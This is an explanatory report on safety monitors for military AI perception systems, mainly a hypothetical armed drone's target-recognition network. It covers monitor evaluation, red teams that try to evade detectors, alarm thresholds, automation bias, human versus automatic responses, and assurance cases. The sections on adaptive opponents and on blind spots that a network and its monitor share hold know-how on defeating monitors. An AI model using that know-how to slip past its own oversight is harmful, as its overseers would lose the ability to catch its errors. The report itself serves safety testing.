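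| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Whether the picture resembles the training data | Limits on brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Whether the network's internal values or outputs suggest an error | Ranges of values from one of the network's last layers, recorded when it found the runway correctly |

Dario and colleagues define out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring more narrowly than usual. Under their definition, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance would count as out-of-model-scope (OMS) methods, because both depend on how the network processed the image. A high score could mean that the image is unusual or that the network has processed an ordinary one incorrectly. Dario and colleagues want testers to judge OMS monitors by the network's errors, not by whether the inputs were unfamiliar.

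The pictures were synthetic views from LARD, a public dataset. The team kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training pictures that fell inside the landing limits. It divided these by runway, using 22 runways for training and five for validation, because pictures of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set. The main test used 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways.

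For a second test, the team added extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise to these pictures, at three levels each. The recorded aircraft positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. A picture counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely enough.

The study's three measures come from an earlier paper. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined them by comparing a system with and without its monitor:

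- Safety Gain is the average improvement in safety from adding the monitor.
- Residual Hazard is the average safety still lost compared with a perfect network.
- Availability Cost is the average loss in mission performance from adding the monitor.

In the general version, Safety Gain can be negative, for example if a false alarm makes a drone land on a busy road. The landing study used a simpler version, in which the three measures are the shares of all pictures where the detector caught an error, missed an error or rejected a correct result. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also applied the same three measures to a car's perception system.

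The results for undamaged pictures, per 1,000, were as follows:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| ODD and OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 |
| OOD and OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, from which Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected 408 of every 1,000 pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors, only 15 fewer. The error rate among the 592 accepted pictures was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The OMS monitor alone lowered the error rate to 18.1% while rejecting only 106 pictures.

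This comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of the ODD monitor, which is designed to enforce the approved conditions. When the aircraft is outside those conditions, the monitor is supposed to reject the picture even if the network has found the runway, but Availability Cost still counts that rejection as a loss.

On damaged pictures, the OOD monitor seemed much stronger. These are four of the 15 results, again per 1,000 pictures:

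| Damage | Network errors | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct results rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, highest level | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |
| Defocus blur, middle level | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 116 |
| Fog, highest level | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Frosted blur, middle level | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |

In the first two rows, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every picture, so a permanent alarm would have scored the same. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 947 of the 1,000 pictures, although the network was right on 707 of the 1,000. Under frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors.

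Under the heaviest noise, the OMS monitor did worse than chance, rejecting 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct results. This is probably partly because it can't check a runway that the network never drew a box around. Dario and colleagues say the monitor is weak because it depends on the network, which the noise also disrupts. They recommend removing clearly unfamiliar pictures first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

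The study also concludes that the monitors currently reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. It doesn't measure detection delay or alarms per hour, because it treats each picture separately.

### What carries over to military sensors

The test design carries over to military sensors better than the results do. Guerin and colleagues, in the paper that defined the three measures, say that results apply only to the tested network in the tested operating domain. To copy the split by runway, a drone builder can keep each flight, place and individual vehicle in only one part of the data. The builder can also check altitude and camera angle before running the network, and report how many correct labels the monitor rejects.

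Each landing picture contains exactly one runway, so a tester can reasonably count the whole picture as an error if the box is wrong. A drone's frame may contain 20 vehicles. If the network labels each one correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only 36% of such frames have no mistakes. A tester who scored whole frames would count most of them as errors, so the tester should score each vehicle instead and count missed vehicles separately.

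The out-of-distribution (OOD) checks need new measurements for each sensor. An infrared picture has no colour saturation, so a tester could measure image noise instead. For radar, the receiver's noise level and the number of unexplained echoes might replace the picture measurements. Testers need normal and abnormal recordings from each sensor to check these substitutes, because the landing study provides no evidence about either one.

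Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on damaged pictures because they consider such damage rare in practice. It may be rare in civilian landings, but on a battlefield smoke and dust can last for hours, and an enemy can produce smoke on purpose.

### Why random unfamiliar images make the test too easy

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* describes the conventional test, which treats the network's validation pictures as familiar and pictures from categories missing from its training as unfamiliar. For the drone, a tester could use random photographs of furniture and animals as the unfamiliar pictures. These would differ from aerial pictures in viewpoint, background, camera and file compression, so the detector could pass without using any information about vehicles.

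Suppose a detector is tested on 900 random photographs and 100 pictures of unfamiliar launchers on ordinary roads. It catches 99% of the photographs and 40% of the launchers, or 93.1% overall. If the drone using it meets only such launchers, the detector catches 40% of them. Adding more random photographs to the test would raise the overall rate without improving the drone's protection.

A better test withholds a condition that the drone could meet in use. The team removes every snowy flight from the training data, the calibration set and the data used to choose the threshold, then tests the detector on snow. It repeats this with a vehicle type, a region and a camera. If the detector catches 92%, 88%, 85% and 35% of the resulting errors, respectively, the average is 75%, but the detector misses most of the errors that occur with the withheld camera.

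The test also needs normal flights from new places, or a detector that raises an alarm at every unfamiliar road would score very well. If the developers improve the detector after seeing the snow results, snow is no longer an independent test, so independent testers should keep at least one condition secret from the developers until the end.

### Simulated faults

Some conditions are too dangerous or too rare to record, so testers have to simulate them. They can blur a recorded video, freeze the camera image, delay one sensor or gradually shift the drone's reported position. Because they choose the frame at which the fault begins, they can measure precisely how long the detector takes to detect it. They can also start with a faint fault and increase it to find out how severe it must be before the detector responds.

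A simulation may leave traces that a real fault would not. If simulated fog covers the picture evenly while real fog hides distant vehicles more than near ones, a detector can learn to recognise the simulated fog instead of real fog. A real fault can also affect several measurements at once. In the landing study, the positions stayed the same while the pictures worsened, which is realistic for a dirty lens, but severe icing could affect both a drone's camera and the way the drone flies. Testers should compare at least a few simulated faults with real ones, such as a camera deliberately put out of focus on the ground.

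### An opponent who adapts

Unlike the weather, an opponent may adapt to the detector. CDAO's slide presentation *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) gives adaptation by adversaries as one reason to continue testing after deployment. Testers can study this with a red team, a group that plays the opponent, observes how the detector responds and tries again.

The red team can look for misses, where the network makes a harmful error and the detector raises no alarm. It can also look for needless alarms, which take up the operators' time and may lead them to ignore the detector. If an opponent raised the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 5% to 20%, the share of real alarms would fall from 1.9% to about 0.5%.

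A fixed collection of known attacks is a weaker test because developers can tune the detector to it. In the 2020 vehicle experiments, the detectors raised an alarm in every run with lines painted on the road. Those lines were an attack on the car's steering network, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against an opponent who is also trying to avoid them.

The 300-trial calculation doesn't apply to a red team's attempts. It assumes that future cases resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but an opponent who finds one approach that works will use it again. One success in 300 attempts could lead to a miss in every later attack, not in 0.3% of them. The most useful results are therefore:

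- how long the red team needed for its first success;
- how often that success could be repeated on another day and with another drone;
- how much the red team knew about the detector;
- whether the attack worked on the flying system or only on stored pictures.

After each fix, the red team should test the detector again from the start. If the team finds no weaknesses, that is evidence only that a team with similar skills, knowledge and time would find none.

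### Public US testing tools

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a Pentagon programme that develops software for testing AI models. *Analytic Tools*, a web page from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists four qualities that JATIC's tools evaluate: robustness, resiliency, explainability and competence. The Pentagon has since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes will continue.

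In the 2024 slides, CDAO limited JATIC to testing AI models, starting with image classification and object detection. CDAO treated the model's integration with other equipment, its use by people and its performance on realistic missions as separate kinds of testing. A drone's model could therefore do well in JATIC's tests even if its alerts reach the operator too late.

Several of the tools suit the tests described above. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters images in realistic ways, including by simulating the effects of sensors. According to NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability*, it can work with MAITE, a standard interface for measuring a model's performance across a set of test conditions. DATAWorks' conference page *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes HEART, which IBM created with JATIC to measure performance under adversarial attack, especially for military uses such as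 drones and surveillance.

DataEval (2026) is open-source software for examining computer-vision data. CDAO funded it, though its documentation says that its contents don't necessarily represent government policy. The software can detect changes in data and look for biases. According to OpenTeams, it can also look for duplicates and statistical outliers. A tester could use it to check whether the test set contains copies of training images before measuring anything else.

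DataEval's *Distribution Shift* distinguishes drift detection, which checks whether a whole batch of new data differs from the reference data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which checks whether a single picture is unusual. A batch can pass the drift test even if it contains a few very strange pictures, because the ordinary ones outnumber them.

The simplest test for drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of training pictures but 70% of this week's pictures fall below a certain brightness, the gap at that brightness is 0.30. Other tests are more sensitive to extreme values or to changes in how features vary together. One of these involves training a second model to tell old pictures from new ones and measuring its AUROC, where 50% means no sign of drift.

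DataEval can also check for label drift by comparing how often each class appears. It can check single images using reconstruction errors, distances to the nearest reference images, or a trained classifier.

Batch size strongly affects drift results. A simple one-sided test at the 5% level detects a rise in average reconstruction error of about 1.645/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of pictures. With 10,000 pictures, that is 0.016, which may make no practical difference to the network. DataEval therefore counts at most 75 pictures in this test, so the smallest rise it can detect is about 0.19. A small batch, however, may fail to reveal a serious change.

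DataEval's documentation also warns that drift tests based on a model's uncertainty can't reveal errors the model makes with confidence. The Air Force's target-recognition program made such errors, and finding them requires true labels. DataEval's drift and OOD results also don't show how many hazards the complete drone misses or how quickly its alerts arrive, so the team still has to fly the test missions to measure both.

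These image tools don't cover the language-model agents that the Pentagon plans to use in command and control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies which methods testers can use now to produce test evidence about such agents, which methods nobody has yet validated for them, and which needs have no candidate method.

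## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

Stopping for every alarm can be the right policy even if only 1.9% of a detector's alarms are real. Whether it is depends on how the harm a stop could prevent compares with the harm a needless stop would cause.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Suppose a needless stop costs C, and a harmful event that nobody prevents costs L. An alarm has just sounded, and p is the probability that harm will follow if the system carries on. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C, assuming that a stop always prevents the harm. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pL, which rearranges to

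p > C / (C + L)

If the loss from ignoring a true alarm (L) is 200 times the loss from stopping for a false one (C), stopping has the lower average loss whenever the alarm's chance of being true is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time is well above that threshold. Ignoring it leads to an average loss of 3.7C, compared with 0.98C for stopping.

The answer changes if hazards are rarer or if the response often comes too late. If only 1 engagement in 10,000 is hazardous, 0.19% of the same detector's alarms are real, which is below the threshold, so the unit should carry on. If the response prevents only a share r of the harm, the threshold rises to C / (C + rL). When r is 0.1, the threshold is 4.8%, so an alarm with a 1.9% chance of being real no longer justifies a stop.

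A monitor produces a score, so the builder has to convert this rule into a score threshold. If π is the share of engagements that are hazardous, and f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of scores in hazardous and safe engagements, the monitor should raise an alarm when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (C / L) × (1 − π) / π

With 1 hazard in 1,000 engagements and L = 200C, the right side is about 5, so a score triggers the alarm only if it is at least five times as likely in a hazardous engagement as in a safe one. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for safe engagements and 1.9 for hazardous ones. The ratio reaches 5 at a score of 1.8. An alarm set there detects 54% of hazards and sounds in 3.6% of safe engagements. If L is 2,000C instead, the threshold score falls to about 0.6, and the alarm detects 91% of hazards but sounds in 28% of safe engagements.

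Engineers can do this arithmetic, but choosing the ratio of L to C is a commander's decision because it means weighing civilian deaths against lost missions. Any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody chose one explicitly. For example, a unit that stops only when the probability of harm exceeds 5% is acting as if L were 19C.

### Operators who stop responding

The rule depends on somebody acting on the alarm. With about 53 false alarms for every real one, there is a 39% chance that an operator's first 50 alarms will all be false. By then the operator has learned that nothing happens after an alarm and may start silencing them without looking, which is known as alarm fatigue.

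In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

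This pattern may not continue down to 1.9%, and soldiers may not behave like students. If both held, operators would respond to about 2% of alarms, and would act on only two of every 100 hazards even if the detector flagged 95. A stricter threshold might flag 70 hazards with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. About 41% of its alarms would be real, and operators who responded to 41% of alarms would act on about 29 hazards. The threshold that minimises losses when the response is automatic can therefore be a poor choice when a human responds.

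Operators can also trust a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports, or to assume that all is well when it reports nothing, without checking other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with a simple flight simulation in which some participants had a highly reliable aid to watch the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, these participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

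A steady record of success makes such errors more likely. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated system while doing two other tasks. They detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied between high and low.

These were laboratory tasks with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) came closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore lead operators to trust the system more without helping them spot its mistakes.

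The drone's operator could ignore the monitor's alarms because most are false, yet still take the absence of an alarm as confirmation that the label "launcher" is correct. An alert should show the evidence, such as the image, the unusual measurement and the reading from a second sensor, so that the operator can check it. Units can also stage known hazards during training and count how many alerts operators act on. The cost calculation should include that response rate as well as the detector's miss rate.

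### Graded responses

A full stop is one of several possible responses. If holding fire for ten seconds does a twentieth as much harm as a full stop, its threshold is about 0.025% instead of 0.5%. If abandoning the mission does ten times as much harm as a full stop, its threshold is 4.8%. The unit can therefore use mild responses when evidence is weak and reserve more harmful ones for strong evidence.

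These are seven responses for the hypothetical drone, with illustrative times:

| Response | Time needed | Who holds authority | If the communications link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record** the frame, score and software version | Under 0.1 seconds | The monitor, under a standing order | The drone stores the data on board, but a crash may destroy them |
| **Warn** the operator | 1 second to arrive, plus several seconds to read | The monitor sends it; the operator decides what to do | Nobody receives the warning, so the monitor moves to a response it can carry out alone |
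| **Ask for confirmation** | 10 to 30 seconds | The operator, or the commander for some targets | The drone treats silence as a refusal |
| **Restrict functions**, for example by lowering the speed limit or disabling vehicle tracking | Under 1 second to impose | The monitor imposes limits that the commander approved; the operator can lift them | The limits stay until landing |
| **Withhold fire** | Under 0.1 seconds, if the weapon is still on board | The monitor or operator imposes it; only the operator can lift it | The drone keeps withholding fire |
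| **Return** | About 8 minutes from 10 km away at 20 m/s | The operator or monitor, along a route that the commander approved | The drone follows the stored route, if it still knows its position |
| **Shut down** | 1 second to cut the motors, plus the fall | The operator or commander; the monitor only in emergencies specified before the flight | The drone shuts down only if those emergency conditions apply |

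Escalation means passing an alert to a person or function with authority to restrict, stop or investigate the system. Because this takes time, the drone's software can withhold fire immediately and then ask an operator for confirmation, so that the weapon doesn't fire before the operator responds.

In the table, the monitor has more power to restrict the drone than to release it, so a false alarm can interrupt a mission but a faulty monitor can't authorise an attack. Systems that defend people are an exception, because withholding fire may get those people killed. The Department of Defense directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The directive lets each programme choose between a warning, a return and a shutdown.

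Shutting down is the least suitable response for most aircraft. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that an Altius drone fell uncontrollably from 2.4 kilometres over a Florida air base. That was a test failure, but deliberately cutting a multi-rotor drone's motors in flight will also drop it on whatever is below.

### When the link fails

A drone can't directly distinguish a silent operator from a failed radio. The ground station can therefore send a short message every second, and the drone can treat the link as lost after several in a row are missing.

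Suppose 1 message in 20 fails by chance, independently of the others. If the drone waits for three missing messages, it will wrongly declare the link lost about once every 2.3 hours of flight. If it waits for five, this happens about once in 39 days of continuous flight, but the drone flies 100 metres before it responds. But hills and jamming block many messages in a row, so the real rate of false declarations will be higher.

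The directive contains no specific rule for a lost link. A weapon that can't stay within its limits can normally get input from the operator, but without a link it can only end the engagement. The programme still has to decide whether the drone then circles, returns or keeps searching without attacking.

An opponent can exploit whatever a drone does when it loses its link. If the drone always flies home, a cheap jammer can end its mission. If it continues and attacks on its own, jamming cuts off the operator while the enemy is interfering. Continuing to search with the weapon locked avoids both results, provided the drone can still navigate. A stored route home is also of little use without navigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* cites a Reuters report that Ukrainian personnel found Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia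 jammed satellite navigation.

### The boats that idled

Stopping in place can be dangerous even for a boat, although it seems safer than for an aircraft. In a May 2025 exercise off California, the US Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 uncrewed boats from a combat ship when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked overnight until 9 a.m. to tow them to shore. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the incident that November, and the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025) quotes the report at length.

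The boats used Lattice, autonomy software from the US company Anduril Industries. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety and security violations and accused Anduril of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* includes the Navy's reply that it had handled the exercise safely.

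Anduril responded to the reports of failed tests in an essay called "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", according to Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*. DroneXL (2025) quotes Anduril as writing that failures and the learning they allow are "an essential and unavoidable part of the development". The Daily Upside reports that the company also said the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and that the coverage had removed their context. Defense Tech Signals agreed that failed tests don't disqualify a product, but objected to a company advertising its systems as ready for battle and then defending their failures as normal for prototypes.

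Anduril's argument is reasonable for testing, since an exercise is the right place to find such a problem, but it doesn't establish whether idling was a suitable fail-safe for boats operating close together. The published accounts also don't explain why the boats rejected their inputs, so readers can't judge whether each boat's decision was reasonable given the information it had.

A stationary boat can be hit by other vessels, as happened two months later during another Navy test off California. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from different manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

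The cost rule can include this danger. Suppose 1 stop in 50 causes a collision as bad as the harm the stop was meant to prevent. With L = 200C, that adds 4C to the average cost of a needless stop and raises the threshold from 0.5% to about 2.4%, so the alarm that is right 1.9% of the time would no longer justify stopping.

A test of one boat can't measure that collision rate. When a shared software fault stops a dozen boats at once, they can block a channel or need more tow boats than are available. The danger also grows with time, since a boat drifting at half a metre a second will travel 18 kilometres in ten hours. Builders should test the stop with the whole group and give each boat a way to report its position while idle. If the steering still works, heading slowly for an agreed holding area may be safer than stopping in a shipping lane.

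### A munition already in flight

Once a drone has released a munition, the only remaining responses are to steer it towards an emptier place, disarm it, destroy it in the air or let it continue. Many munitions lack the equipment for the first three.

Suppose a guided bomb travels at 200 m/s towards a vehicle 4 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 20 seconds. To land 300 metres to one side, it has to turn with a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s² for

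t = √(2 × 300 / 30) ≈ 4.5 seconds

Software on board must therefore decide within 15.5 seconds of release. If an operator needs eight seconds to decide and the radio link adds one, the alert has to come within 6.5 seconds.

At 6.5 seconds, the bomb is still 2.7 kilometres from the vehicle. If the bomb's camera spreads 640 pixels across a 20-degree view, a twelve-metre bus is about eight pixels long. The bus is much easier to recognise at 15.5 seconds, when it is about 24 pixels long, but the operator's deadline has passed by then.

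Diverting the bomb also requires somewhere safer for it to land. If there is a 10% chance that the vehicle is a bus and a 2% chance that people are in the field beside it, diverting reduces the expected harm, assuming similar casualties in either place. Over a town, there may be nowhere safer to send it. Disarming the bomb can prevent the explosion, but the casing may still kill someone on impact, and the unexploded charge is left on the ground.

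The directive classes certain homing munitions as semi-autonomous if crews launch them using tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. Those tactics can't guarantee that the view stays clear. A bus travelling at 15 m/s covers 300 metres during the bomb's 20-second flight, so it can enter an area that was empty at release. If the munition can't receive or generate an abort command, the unit has to allow for this before release by using a shorter range, a smaller search area or a lower alarm threshold.

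### Human or automatic response

US policy has started to allow software a larger role. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report in June. The doctrine describes an expected move from current systems, in which a human starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

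The same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new wording is therefore evidence of what military planners expect but doesn't show that such a system is in use.

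Others want to leave the decision to a person. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former leader of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, begins with a 27-hour firefight in 2009 and argues for human judgment. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports on a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon partly because the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

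One argument for leaving the decision to a human is that an operator may know things the drone may have no sensor for, such as that a convoy is carrying refugees or that a ceasefire began an hour ago. The other is that a commander can answer for an order in a way that software can't. Both arguments are weaker if the operator sees only the network's label and has two seconds to press a button, because the operator then has no extra information and no time to use it, but may still be blamed.

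Supporters of automatic responses point to cases where waiting for a person means acting too late. A missile detected 16 kilometres from a ship and flying towards it at 800 m/s will arrive in 20 seconds. If the ship's radar needs four seconds to confirm the track and an interceptor needs eight to reach the missile, eight seconds remain for a decision. The Patriot crew in 2003 also had very little time. The directive partly allows for this by exempting certain operator-supervised systems from its senior review when they defend against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks with more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one).

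Much of the disagreement is about using force, and a monitor usually responds by preventing it. Someone who insists that a human approve every attack can still let software block one. Automatically blocking fire is harder to defend on the ship, where holding fire could lead to as many deaths as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If C equals L, the defenders should hold fire only if they think firing is more likely than not to cause harm.

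For the drone, the choice depends partly on how well its operators review alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 engagements, the detector caught 95 hazards, missed five and raised 4,995 false alarms. With L = 200C, stopping automatically on every alarm gives a total loss of 5,995C, of which 4,995C comes from needless stops and 1,000C from missed hazards.

Suppose instead that an operator reviews each alarm in time and correctly dismisses 90% of the false ones. The total is then about 3,400C if the operator also wrongly dismisses 10% of the real alarms, and about 9,100C if the operator wrongly dismisses 40% of them. The two policies have the same total when that percentage is about 24%, so operator review is better below it and the automatic stop is better above it. A programme can measure the percentage by staging hazards among normal engagements, with the workload and time limits of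 a real mission.

| Condition | Favours a human decision | Favours an automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Longer than detection, communication, decision and action combined | Shorter than that total |
| Information | The operator has facts that the monitor lacks | The operator sees only the monitor's result |
| Communications | A reliable link | A jammed link or none |
| Effect of stopping | Stopping could cause a collision or leave people undefended | The system has a safe state that it can hold |
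| Number of alarms | Few enough to examine each one | So many that operators dismiss them unread |

Some situations call for both an automatic response and the operator's judgement. A drone with a jammed link, for example, may need to respond automatically even though only the operator knows about a ceasefire. Withholding fire is then the better default, because the operator can order the attack later if the link returns, but nobody can reverse a strike on a refugee convoy.

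The new doctrine's phrase "human monitoring" does not specify what the person will be able to do. If software starts each action and the person only watches, an operator who misses a problem has in effect allowed the attack. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people often miss problems when an aid gives no warning, so a wrong label that the monitor fails to flag is more likely to end in an attack.

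A weapon's official category is not enough to determine how a monitor should respond. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the military has fielded some weapons as semi-autonomous, a category in which policy assumes that an operator selects the targets, even though they can act autonomously. A monitor on such a weapon should record which mode is active and prevent the weapon from firing if it selects a target without the operator.

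## Using monitoring evidence in approval and continued use

A monitor supplies part of the evidence for deciding whether the drone may carry a weapon and, later, whether it may continue to carry one. An assurance case organises that evidence into an argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

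For an armed version of the hypothetical drone, the main claim might be that at most 1 engagement in 1,000 ends in an attack on the wrong object, over the roads of one district and in daylight. The monitor enters through the supporting claims (values are illustrative):

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Event that reopens approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a monitor, the drone would attack the wrong object in at most 1 engagement in 100 | Labelled test flights over places and vehicles left out of training | Missions resemble the test flights | The unit moves to another region, or the enemy fields a new vehicle |
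| The monitor misses at most 10% of those errors | Staged errors, with the threshold fixed beforehand | Conditions that mislead the network don't also mislead the monitor | Investigators find a wrong attack that raised no alarm |
| An alarm stops the attack in time | Timed tests with the drone's own computer and radio link | Operators respond as they did in the tests | An alert arrives after the weapon has left the drone |
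| The other claims still hold today | Logs of software versions, sensor faults and drift across the fleet | The logs are complete | The supplier updates the network, or a drift alarm has no known cause |

The programme should fill in the last column before fielding the drone, because a unit that already depends on it has reasons to explain away a bad event.

Most of the risk lies in the assumptions. For example, if every test flight took place in summer, the evidence for the 1 in 100 figure no longer supports the claim in January, even though it is still correct for the flights tested.

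### The York methods

The University of York has developed two methods for building such a case. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers a single machine-learning component, such as the drone's network. It has six stages:

| AMLAS stage | What the team has to show for the drone's network |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which safety requirements of the whole drone depend on the network |
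| Safety requirements | What those mean for the network, such as a maximum rate of wrong "launcher" labels, including in haze |
| Data management | That the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements |
| Model learning | That the design and training choices suit the requirements |
| Model verification | That the network meets the requirements on data its developers did not use |
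| Model deployment | That the drone stays safe despite the errors the network will still make |

The monitor belongs mainly to the last stage. By then the team has estimated how often the network is wrong and has to explain how the rest of the drone handles those errors. A monitor that itself learns from data, such as an autoencoder, also needs to go through all six stages. Its training images can have the same gaps as the network's, and a team that treats the monitor as ordinary software may never look for them.

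SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system and its surroundings. The team starts by defining the operating context and the hazardous scenarios within it, then works through a safe operating concept, the safety requirements and the design. Later stages deal with hazardous failures, operation outside the defined context, and verification. SACE produces the system requirements that AMLAS starts from.

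A detector of unfamiliar inputs matters most in the stage of the argument that covers operation outside the context. The team has to show how the drone will recognise that it has left its context, and that what it does next is safe. Good detection satisfies only the first requirement. The US Navy boats that idled off California may have correctly rejected their inputs, but a team making the case for them would still have had to show that a dozen drifting boats were acceptable.

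Both methods structure an argument, but neither provides the numbers or guarantees that the assumptions are true. A case can therefore be complete in form and still rely on a miss rate measured in the wrong tests.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

The second row of the drone's case contains the assumption most likely to be wrong. The chance that a wrong attack gets past the monitor is

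P(fails and missed) = P(fails) × P(missed, given that it fails)

If the system fails in 1 engagement in 100 and the monitor misses 10% of failures, a failure will go undetected in 1 engagement in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001). This equals the rate in the main claim, which leaves no margin.

Suppose the network and the monitor share a blind spot, such as a bus under camouflage netting whose features match a launcher's. If the monitor therefore misses 60% of failures, wrong attacks occur in 6 of every 1,000 engagements (0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006). A fleet of 40 drones, each making one engagement a day, would then make a wrong attack about every four days instead of every 25.

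Testers can measure a monitor's miss rate as 10% when the true rate is 60%. Suppose 90,000 engagements produce 900 failures. The shared blind spot causes 500 of them, and the monitor misses them all. It also misses 10% of the other 400, or 40, which makes 540 misses in 900 failures, or 60%. If the testers staged only failures like those 400, because nobody had thought of netting, they would measure a miss rate of 10%, which would be correct only for the kind of failure they staged.

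Multiplying the failure rate by a general-purpose miss rate is therefore a mistake. The second factor has to be the miss rate on the failures that this network makes, in the conditions where it makes them. Several steps help to estimate it:

- Collect the network's actual errors from test flights and run the monitor on those, instead of on random unfamiliar pictures.
- Report the miss rate separately for each cause, because an average can hide one weak condition that an opponent is able to produce.
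- Give the monitor a source of information that the network doesn't use, such as an infrared camera or a laser rangefinder, then check that the two really do fail at different times.

An opponent can also raise the failure rate. If netting increases it from 1% to 5% and the monitor misses 60% of failures, 30 in 1,000 engagements fail undetected, which is thirty times the figure in the main claim.

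Sampling error adds uncertainty even without a blind spot. Suppose the team observed 10 failures in 1,000 independent engagements and 10 misses in 100 staged failures. The estimates are 1% and 10%, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. Their upper 95% limits are about 1.7% and 16.4%, which multiply to 2.8 in 1,000. The evidence is therefore consistent with the main claim, but also with a rate nearly three times as high.

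The calculation should also include how operators respond to alarms. If the monitor misses 10% of failures and operators wrongly dismiss 10% of the true alarms, another 9% of failures are detected but ignored. The rate of missed or ignored failures then rises from 1 to 1.9 in 1,000.

### Quiet monitors in service

Once the drone is in use, the unit sees the monitor's alarms but not the failures the monitor misses. If the drone fails in 10 of 1,000 engagements, a monitor that misses 10% of failures raises nine true alarms, while one that misses 60% raises four. A drone with the worse monitor would therefore look safer on a chart of alarms per month.

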